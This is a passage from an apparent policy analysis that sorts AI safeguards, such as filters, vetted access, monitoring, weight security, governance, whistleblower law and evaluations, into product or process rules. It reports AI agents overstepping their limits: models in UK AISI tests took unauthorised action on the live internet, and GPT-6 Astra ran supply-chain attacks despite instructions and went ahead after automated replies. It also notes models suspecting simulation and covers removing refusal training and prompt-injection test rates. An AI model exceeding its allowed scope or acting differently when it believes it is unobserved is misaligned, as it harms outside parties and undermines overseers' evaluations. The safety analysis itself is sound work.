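These results are for a narrow filter aimed at weapons of mass destruction, tested by early 2026 on Claude Opus 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The filters on Anthropic's latest models are much broader. At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic reported that its filters fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that it had tuned them to catch some harmless requests. The biology filter deliberately covered some content that was very probably innocent, as a safety margin. The August update cut biology diversions by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests, and the September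 release cut the cyber filter's interventions per session by about 60 per cent.

None of these numbers can be compared with the 0.05 per cent, because a session may contain hundreds of requests and some of the diversions were correct. The figure of about 1 per cent of computation may not apply to the broad filters.

Filters pass the trace test, and the harm they prevent arises in use. Buyers notice when a filter gets in their way. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users were looking to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But buyers cannot tell how well a filter stops a determined attacker. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts on the newest weapons filter to find one serious breach, and no ordinary customer will repeat that.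 Commercial pressure therefore favours filters that annoy people less, and their effectiveness depends on the developer's conscience or a regulator.

### One set of weights, several products

Some developers relax their safeguards for customers who prove who they are and what work they do. OpenAI announced such a scheme for security professionals in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

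An identity check for a hosted model determines which responses the customer will get afterwards. Anyone who fails it receives a different system, so the practice passes the trace test. By contrast, a condition of sale can leave the product unchanged. A shop that asks for proof of age before selling a kitchen knife sells everyone the same knife, and Howse and Regan's imagined rule that shops may sell certain tuna only on Thursdays doesn't change the fish.

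Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Anthropic collected one body of training data, trained one model and published one system card for both. It put Fable on general sale but offered Mythos only to vetted customers.

When a customer sends Fable a request, a probe examines the model's internal activations and passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a second classifier. If the two together block the request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually writes the response. Biology has its own classifier, with Claude Opus 5 as the fallback. The table gives the result for several kinds of request.

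| Request | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write ordinary software | Answers | Answers |
| Find security flaws in source code | Answers | Answers |
| Find flaws in a compiled program, or write an attack that exploits one | Opus 4.8 usually answers | Answers customers approved for cyber work |
| Explain a blood test | Answers, with occasional false alarms | Answers |
| Design a drug molecule | Opus 5 answers | Answers approved life scientists |

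Anthropic divides cyber requests by whether attackers or defenders gain more from the skill. Its filter blocks requests to find flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source code of the programs they protect.

Fable and Mythos are the same for most requests. When the first pair launched in June, Anthropic said that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no diversion, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions. The two differ greatly on some cyber tasks. In one Anthropic test, models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98 per cent of trials (245 of 250) and Opus 5 in 52.4 per cent. Anthropic did not report a score for Fable, because the filters fire so consistently on these tests that its cyber performance is nearly identical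 to that of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 does no better than the newer Opus 5, the average gap between Fable and Mythos on these tasks is at least 45 percentage points.

A smaller gap appears in work unrelated to attacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for coding agents. Some of the difference may be chance, but Anthropic thinks the filters probably lower Fable's scores, because a weaker model finishes the tasks they interrupt.

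The harm that distinguishes the two versions would occur in use, when somebody attacked a computer network or built a weapon. Fable customers can detect the difference because Anthropic's policy since June has been to tell users whenever another model takes over. The company has also passed the split test, since it already sells both versions at once.

Anthropic sells at least four products from one production process. One gives life scientists access to Mythos with the biology restrictions relaxed but the cyber restrictions still in place. Another is Claude Security, an application that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for human review. Its customers benefit from Mythos 5.1 without direct access to it.

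A rule about how Anthropic trains its models or guards the weights would affect all of them equally. Only a rule about delivery can treat them differently. The pair also suggests that such a rule need not spread across borders. In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, a filter is a late fork. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations, so the same weights already came with different safeguards in different countries. A national rule requiring a filter would hinder local criminals somewhat, but a criminal abroad with an unfiltered account could still attack that country's hospitals.

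A developer can have other reasons to offer one version worldwide. In July 2026 Anthropic signed a European code of practice on AI-generated content, which required it to put an invisible watermark in text from its new models. A watermark passes the trace test, because a detector can work only if marked text differs statistically from unmarked text. It fails the buyer-check test for almost everyone, because at first only regulators, researchers and some other organisations could use the detector.

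A company could presumably mark text for European customers alone. Anthropic announced no such limit, and described the watermark as a feature of all models released after 2 August. One plausible reason is that text written for a customer in Ohio may appear on a website in Paris. Siegmann and Anderljung gave another reason in 2022, in discussing labels on AI-generated content. They thought that removing a label outside Europe might come to look dishonest.

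OpenAI also gives users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch the public version would do defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but would not create attacks. A small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI plans to widen access through its security programme, Daybreak.

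If these testers have the same weights with the filters relaxed, Astra is a second case like Fable and Mythos. If they have a version with different refusal training, the versions separate slightly earlier, in post-training. Either way, the public and the testers receive different products from the same pre-training run.

### Monitoring that honest customers never meet

A filter checks one exchange as it happens, while monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges, often after the event, and may lead to a warning, a tighter limit or a closed account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals, classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption". In June, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI also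 monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, which OpenAI says takes significant computation.

An honest customer of such a service gets the same answers as if nobody were watching. The trace test in its simplest form would therefore find nothing, because it compares responses to one request at a time, and monitoring responds to what an account has done before. The remedy is to count the account's history as part of the input. Write h for everything the account has sent so far. A practice is then a product attribute if

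P₁(· | x, h) ≠ P₀(· | x, h) for at least one request x and one history h.

Monitoring that can close an account over past requests is a product attribute because it can change the response a customer receives. Someone who spends a week asking for help with breaking into hospital networks and then asks for a cake recipe may be told that the account is closed if the provider monitors use, but will get the recipe if it doesn't. For nearly every history that real customers have, the response is the same with or without monitoring.

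A feature can be part of a product even if almost no buyer encounters it, as an airbag is part of a car although most drivers never see it inflate. But a mechanic can inspect an airbag, while the people and computers that monitor accounts are somewhere else. It seems best to treat the developer's ability to stop or ban an account as part of the product, and the investigation behind it as part of the process. A developer that doubled its team of investigators would be changing how it runs the service, and the product would change only through the accounts that the larger team closed.

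Some monitoring does not change the product. If a developer only stores its records, or reports a suspect to the police but leaves the account open, every response stays the same. Under the trace test, such monitoring is a process rule, although the harm it addresses arises in use. The same was true of the brake-pad maker's batch records.

Monitoring is close to a pure credence quality. A customer who follows the rules cannot tell whether it exists, and a banned customer learns only that the developer caught one case. A government that wants monitoring will need auditors or inspectors who can see the records.

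Business customers did notice one part of the monitoring, the storage of their data. In September Anthropic announced a different arrangement, developed with more than 100 customers, in which customers keep the records on their own cloud systems and by default do any human review themselves. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no storage. Anthropic had gone from one rule for everybody to several versions in three months, so monitoring passes the split test, at least by type of customer. Splitting it by country has an added drawback, because attackers everywhere would have a reason to open accounts in any market where a developer stopped watching them.

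### When the buyer gets the weights

Nearly all of this depends on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers a host keeps after release but loses over any downloaded copy: monitoring use, limiting it, cutting off accounts, updating the safeguards, investigating abuse and withdrawing the model.

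Server-side filters, monitoring and bans are not product attributes for a buyer of published weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the buyer decides whether to run it. An identity check can restrict who downloads the weights from the developer, but not who receives copies from those customers.

Refusal training does reach the buyer, because it is in the weights. It therefore passes the trace test on the day of the download, but it may not last long after that. Toh and Jain review experiments in which researchers removed it. One group undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta published in 2023, for less than 200 dollars of computation. Another group needed only about a hundred examples to remove safety training. In a further experiment, extra training on harmless material also weakened a model's refusals.

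These models are old, and developers may since have found ways to make refusals harder to remove. But anyone with a copy of a model can try to remove them as often as they like, unobserved. Researchers have also removed the protections from a hosted model through a service that lets customers train it further, but there the developer could have noticed and cut off their access.

A refusal that the buyer can remove is still a product attribute, just as a speed limiter is part of a new van even if the owner could unscrew it. But it protects outsiders only from buyers who leave it in place. A law requiring refusals in published models would affect careless users but do little to stop capable criminals.

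The split test also comes out differently for published weights. A developer could publish a strict version in one country and a lax version in another, but anyone in the strict country could download the lax one. A strict country can control what its residents get from hosted models, but what they get from published weights depends on what developers in every other country publish.

European liability law follows the same division, though some cases are uncertain. The European Union's directive exempts free and open-source software only if its maker developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, so a company that publishes weights to promote its business may well be liable for them. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer under the directive.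 That seems to include a person who removes a model's refusals and republishes it.

However, the definition of a substantial modification has a gap. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a change counts only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. A careful developer would foresee that people will remove the refusals, since researchers have been doing it for years. Read literally, the definition could therefore exclude a copy with its refusals removed, and courts will have to decide whether to read it that way.

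A cloud company can also download a model with published weights, add its own filters and monitoring, and sell access. Its customers then receive safeguards that the developer never supplied, and a rule requiring a filter would have to bind the cloud company. A model that its developer meant to keep private can lose safeguards if its weights are stolen. Fable's filters are not in its weights, so a thief who copied them would have Mythos without the filters and would have only the refusal training left to remove.

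## Weight security, internal governance and whistleblower rules

A thief who copied the weights behind Claude Fable 5.1 would have a more dangerous system than most of Anthropic's customers can buy, but those customers would still get the same responses from the same servers. Weight security is therefore about as clear a process rule as any of the nine practices. A developer's internal governance and its treatment of staff who report dangers also don't directly change the delivered system, but both have effects over time that make them harder to classify.

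### Guarding the weights

Weight security means keeping people from copying or altering a model's weights without permission. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which described 38 ways of attacking weights and set out five security levels for defences. RAND defined each level by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker the defence should stop |
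|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in operations they treat as a top priority |

Developers have since reported controls against both outsiders and insiders. When Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported requiring two people to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers, and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

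A limit on how fast servers can send data out works because model weights are a very large file and answers are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the file is one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer caps each server at one megabyte per second, copying the file from one server takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A server that writes 10,000 words a second for customers sends only about 60 kilobytes a second, so the cap doesn't delay answers.

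The trace test finds nothing here. For every request, the distribution of responses is the same with the cap as without it.

The harm test gives a less clear result. The theft happens on the developer's side, but any injury comes later, when the thief or someone who got the file from him uses the model, perhaps to break into a hospital's network. If the test depends on when the injury occurs, this is a harm of use, even though nobody bought anything. Similarly, a quarry's lock on its explosives protects people whom a thief might blow up, but a builder who buys the explosives gets the same goods with or without the lock.

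The people at risk from a stolen model have no contract with the developer and cannot demand better security. The developer would lose sales and reputation after a theft but would not bear most of the damage, so it has too little reason to pay for the best protection.

Ordinary customers can't check any of this. A very large customer can demand more, and two American senators want the Pentagon to do so. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes their proposal, which would apply to companies with defence contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total, if the company or the developer of the model it uses has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. These contractors would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of or tampering with model weights. They would have to renew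 the report at least every 90 days and disclose within 72 hours anything that posed an acute national security risk. Guidance on insider threats would be voluntary, as Vincent (2026) also reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill is at an early stage, and it would require contractors to describe their security without setting a minimum standard. Still, it shows how a buyer with enough money can get information about a production process that it couldn't get from the product itself.

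Weight security also fails the split test. A developer serves many countries from copies of the same weights, and guarding a copy in Dublin does little good if an identical one in Texas is easy to steal. If one country forces a developer to secure all its copies, people everywhere are safer. But the developer must pay for that security, and its foreign rivals may not have to. The steel makers raised the same difficulty about furnace filters.

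### Security measures that customers can see

Some measures against copying do change the product. Through distillation, a rival can copy much of a hosted model's skill without obtaining its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Attackers may also be able to infer facts about the weights from detailed numerical data that an interface returns with its answers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Developers have responded by restricting or withdrawing such features.

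Several developers have also begun to withhold the long reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. They give customers a summary or nothing, because the raw text contains the steps as well as the result and is therefore valuable to anyone trying to copy the model.

The trace test detects these measures because what the interface returns is part of the response. If one version of a service returns the full reasoning and another returns a summary, the two almost never produce the same text for a request that triggers long reasoning, so the gap between their output distributions is close to its maximum of 1. Hiding the reasoning affects every customer who would have received it, whereas refusals affect only forbidden requests, which most customers never make.

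Hidden reasoning is therefore a product attribute, although it protects the same asset as server-room locks. The harm test also points to use, since a copier has to use the product to copy it. Customers can see that the reasoning is missing but not why. The developer may fear copying, or may not want people to read embarrassing or dangerous material that never reaches the final answer. Splitting is easy because a developer can change a setting to send full reasoning to approved customers or to one country.

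Each measure therefore has to be classified separately, whatever its purpose. Suppose a law told developers only to "protect models against copying". A developer could comply by withdrawing features from its interface, such as the model's visible reasoning, without improving its server security. Customers who had used the reasoning to check how the model reached an answer would be worse off, and a spy with a password to the server could copy the model as easily as before. A legislature that wants better server security should require it explicitly.

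### Who decides inside the company

Internal governance covers the people and bodies that handle risk in a company. A developer may have a senior officer responsible for risk, a board committee that supervises that officer, an internal audit team that checks whether staff follow the rules, and someone with authority to stop a training run or release.

Few developers had committed to much of this when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Companies also wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, but left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. The scores rate published documents, so a company with an effective audit team that its framework did not mention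 would also have scored zero on internal audit.

A company that adopted the best governance commitment found among the twelve companies would have scored 75 per cent, while the median was 20 per cent. This gap was wider than in the other three areas that Stelling and colleagues examined. One explanation they offer is that methods for analysing AI risk are still under development, while governance can draw on precedents from other industries. Banks and airlines, for example, already have internal auditors.

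The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, covers some of this ground. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of its four layers. The companies agreed to:

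1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (roughly, how far a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
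4. appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and see that problems are fixed.

The last three layers are process rules. For example, whether a committee of directors reads a report about a model doesn't change how the model responds to customers. The first layer includes both process rules and product attributes. Monitoring a model during training is part of the process, but whether the model breaks into other people's computers is a product attribute that affects customers who let it operate software.

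None of the four layers gives a named person the power to halt training or a release. They refer to fixing problems, which a company can do without stopping either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, though they will meet to work out standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text does allow that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

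Companies usually publish the names of board committee members, but outsiders can't learn whether a committee has ever overruled anybody. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose closing this gap with auditors who can see confidential records, training processes and internal models, and who can interview staff. They define four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and considers the top two not yet feasible. The accord leaves the depth of the audit to each company, so a signatory could comply by hiring an evaluator who sees little beyond what the company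 chooses to provide.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outside customers. A rule about products would not cover such a model.

On the harm test, governance resembles the pesticide ban, since a good committee may prevent a theft from the server room one month and a dangerous release the next. The split test gives a clearer answer, because a company has one board, which can't supervise risk for French customers and ignore it for Brazilian ones.

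The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers of the most capable AI systems to undergo review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the start of December, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audit requirements for the use of AI systems to build new models.

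### Staff who speak out

Employees' freedom to raise safety concerns is not a product attribute, because it can differ between firms that sell identical products. Suppose two developers sell the same model with the same weights, filters, account rules and prices. Staff at Firm A can take a safety concern to a manager or a regulator without losing anything, while staff at Firm B have signed contracts that would make them forfeit their shares for doing so. Both firms' models would give the same distribution of responses to any request, so a customer could not tell from the responses which firm was answering.

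Firm B has a real counterpart. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter about confidentiality agreements. Ordinary whistleblower laws had not helped them, because those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried them were not illegal.

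Customers still have a reason to prefer Firm A, because a year without disclosures from its staff is better evidence that it has no hidden fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a serious fault in its model. Firm A's staff would have a 60 per cent chance of making such a fault public within a year, and Firm B's staff a 5 per cent chance. Assume also that nobody raises false alarms. After a year with no disclosures, the chance that Firm A has a hidden fault is 0.04/0.94, or about 4 per cent. For Firm B it is 0.095/0.995, or about 9.5 per cent, which is barely lower than at the start.

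California and the European Union protect such staff in different ways, as would a bill in the American Congress. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added whistleblower rules to the state's labour code, and Digital Policy Alert records them as in force since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the law bars developers from adopting any policy or contract that stops protected staff from making certain reports. In Europe, a one-sentence article of the AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

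| | SB 53 | EU directive, for the AI Act | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Protects these reports since 2 August 2026 | Not passed |
| Who is protected | Employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, "substantial and specific" dangers and security lapses |
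| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and company investigators | Internal and official channels, including the EU's AI Office | Internal and government channels |

Sayidali and colleagues point out that California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an engineer found a weakness likely to let criminals shut down one hospital, the danger could fall below that threshold. In Europe, the rules would cover the engineer's report only if it concerned a breach of the AI Act. The federal bill would probably cover it, since Congress has for decades protected government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, and the courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe.

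European protection is also new and uneven. Member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that this year's amendments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so there are fewer legal breaches to report. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who report to the AI Office should get an acknowledgement within seven working days and hear within fourteen whether it can handle the case. The office promises to tell them about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

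The federal bill has come close to a vote but has not had one. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the bill does not pass before a new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

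The bill would help to enforce weight security because it protects reports of lapses that may lead to the theft of AI technology or its acquisition by foreign entities. Customers cannot detect such lapses, and an auditor may arrive months too late, but an engineer who sees an unlocked server can report it the same day. Staff will also be the first to notice some faults in the model itself. SB 53's critical incidents include a model using deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

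Whistleblower rules protect against two kinds of harm. The first is retaliation, which harms employees at work, like the unfair dismissals in Scharpf's list of process rules. The second comes from the hazards employees report, which may harm anyone during production or use.

A company can limit whistleblower protection by where its staff work, but not by where its customers live. It could give rights to engineers in San Francisco and withhold them from engineers in London. It could not limit the benefit of its engineers' warnings to Californian customers, because a fault reported in San Francisco may be in a model that people use in Paris. Whistleblower protection therefore fails the split test as defined here, which concerns buyers. Even so, California's rule will not necessarily change how a developer treats staff elsewhere.

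Congress may also treat rules on how AI is built differently from rules on how it is used. The wider draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, but leave in place state rules on how people use AI. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Her reworked FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one.

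### Whether governance improves later models

A year later, one of Firm A's engineers has reported a filter that fails on questions in Portuguese, and a colleague has repaired it. At Firm B, an engineer who noticed the same fault kept quiet. The two products now differ because Firm A's engineer was free to speak out. A critic could therefore argue that governance and whistleblower protection pass the trace test after all, since they improve every later model. The argument even applies to weight security, because a developer that keeps its lead over rivals may have more time to make its next model safe.

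The reply is to fix the model version and the time horizon. A version is one recipe of training and delivery, with its data, refusal training, filters and account rules. The horizon runs from the day the developer puts the version on sale until it replaces or changes it. The trace test then compares two ways of arriving at the same version, v, which differ only in the practice. The practice belongs to the process if

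P₁(· | x, h, v) = P₀(· | x, h, v) for every request x and every history h.

Holding the version fixed still separates product attributes from production-process rules. Refusal training is part of the recipe, so a developer that drops it has made a different version. But Firm B could follow Firm A's whole recipe, including the repaired filter, while keeping its staff silent. The repair is therefore an attribute of the new version, while the engineer's freedom to report the fault is part of how the company came to make it.

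Without some limit of this kind, the trace test would classify every rule as a product rule. Rules on working time and maternity leave would qualify, for example, because well-rested engineers make fewer mistakes. Scharpf's category of process rules would then be empty, and governments could not use the product/process distinction to decide anything.

But the effect the critic describes is real and may be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer releases five versions a year. Each has a 4 per cent chance of a serious fault if nobody in the company can stop a release, and a 1 per cent chance if somebody can. Over three years and fifteen releases, the chance of at least one serious fault is 46 per cent without that authority and 14 per cent with it. A hospital signing a three-year contract should therefore ask who can stop a release, just as a bank asks about a borrower's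 managers before it lends. Any single version, though, is either sound or faulty, and it would be the same version if the company had reached it by luck.

For hosted models the horizon can be very short, because a developer can change a filter in an afternoon. The authority to stop is the hardest case, since a company can use it on a model already in service. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers got no answer from either model, which plainly changed what they received. As with monitoring, the ability to switch off a hosted model is part of the product, and the rule about which officer may give the order is part of the process. For published weights, only the process rule remains, and it has to take effect before release.

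## Model evaluations and published test results

An officer who can stop a release needs grounds for doing so, and these usually come from tests of the model. Developers, governments and specialist firms run these tests, which are called evaluations. The word is also used for the reports that developers publish afterwards. A law that required "evaluation" without defining it could oblige a company to do any of four things, some of which concern the product and others the production process.

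### Four activities with one name

Some evaluations test the system as customers get it, with its filters, hidden instructions and account rules. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, came close to this by testing a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. It used 1,810 attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 8.5 per cent with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

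Others test a variant that nobody can buy. The variant may be an earlier checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training, or the finished model without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with the cyber classifiers disabled. OpenAI said the purpose was to measure the model's underlying capability. Similarly, a car laboratory could crash a car without airbags to learn how strong the frame is.

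A gate is a test whose result determines whether work continues. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, its safety framework required stronger safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI paused a large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, then restarted it on 28 August.

Finally, "evaluation" can mean the published report, usually a system card. The same test runs may serve several purposes. For example, a company can test a checkpoint, delay the release because of the score, and then publish the score in the system card.

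### Why testing belongs to the process

If a developer tests a finished model and does nothing with the result, the weights, filters and account rules stay the same, so the evaluation is a process step under the trace test.

Publishing a test result doesn't change the model's responses, but it gives buyers information they would not otherwise have. Crash-test ratings work the same way. Crashing test cars doesn't make the cars on sale safer, but in the United States the government's star rating appears on the window sticker of a new car. Trade law also treats mandatory labels as technical rules, including labels about production methods. If the delivered product includes its accompanying documents, a published result is a product attribute, though it is an attribute of the documents and not of the model's behaviour.

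A factory inspector looks at the welding and the maintenance records and reports to an agency or the company's management. The buyer gets the same car and no document, so the inspection is part of the production process. The same is true of a model evaluation that only managers or regulators see.

The result can also have consequences for what the company sells. Write s(v) for the score of version v on a test of dangerous behaviour, where a higher score is worse, and c for the pass mark. A rule that only requires the test lets the developer sell any version. A rule that allows the sale of v only if

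s(v) ≤ c

keeps the failing versions off the market. This pass mark is a product rule, like Euro 7's exhaust limits, and the test is the means of checking compliance. The buyer is affected by what the company does after a failure, when it repairs the model, adds a filter or withholds the release.

Developers have both repaired products and withheld releases. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attack that exploited them succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says this kind of testing has strengthened safeguards in widely used products. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, says OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over unauthorised attacks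 of the kind UK AISI had seen from GPT-6 Astra in simulations.

A test that a model must pass before release works as a product rule only if outsiders can tell which results would fail it. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A company with such a threshold can test a model carefully and still release it whatever the results.

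The table applies the four tests, with gates on release and on training in separate rows because they differ.

| Activity | Trace in what the buyer gets? | Where the harm arises | Can a buyer check it? | Can the company limit it to one market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the shipped system | No | Use | Partly, by running similar tests | Only if other markets get a different version |
| Testing a variant | No | Use or production | No | No, because all versions share the weights |
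| Gate on release | Yes, if failure changes or withholds the model | Use | Sees the released model but not the decision | Yes, by releasing elsewhere |
| Gate on training or internal use | No | Mostly production | No | No |
| Publishing a report | Yes, as a document | Mostly use | Can read it but seldom verify it | Hardly, once it is online |

Testing can also cause harm. In the July evaluation, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the others. Neither was on sale in the configuration AISI tested, so a safety rule that covered only what buyers receive would not have applied to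 either.

### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI designed another evaluation in response to incidents like this one and ran it on Astra before the public release, with the model's cyber classifiers off. Astra was given difficult security challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. AISI also made it look as if someone had accidentally left an internet connection open. Astra could not reach a real network, and other language models simulated the response to everything it did. The evaluation tested whether Astra would stay within the challenge or attack outside software that other people depend on (a supply-chain attack).

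According to OpenAI's card, Astra engaged in this behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI stated the limits more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent). Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions in 81 per cent of cases, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

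AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, with worse figures. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), reports attacks in 4 of 49 samples with explicit limits, from a subset of the scenarios. That is about 8 per cent, but with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent.

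The gap between 12 and 29.2 per cent could come from different scenarios, a different way of counting or further runs. Each explanation would mean something different to a customer, who cannot tell from the percentages alone which one is right.

The evaluation is a variant test because AISI used a pre-release model and ran it without classifiers. It therefore provides evidence about the weights and only indirect evidence about the service. AISI acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. Publishing the result still gave customers who let Astra operate software a way to reduce the risk without changing the model. The rate in OpenAI's card fell by a factor of 30 when the instructions were clearer, and any customer can write clear instructions.

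AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked only when it rightly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behavior in real use. In earlier incidents, however, models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them.

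### What a system card contains

The card that reported AISI's early figures mixes facts about the system on sale with facts about other versions of the model and about OpenAI. The table sorts some of these facts by what the testers examined.

| OpenAI reports that… | What the testers examined | What the fact concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.0% of adversarial workplace tasks | The model with the instructions that users get by default | Shipped system |
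| Astra applies age limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol | The model with its protections for under-18s | Shipped system |
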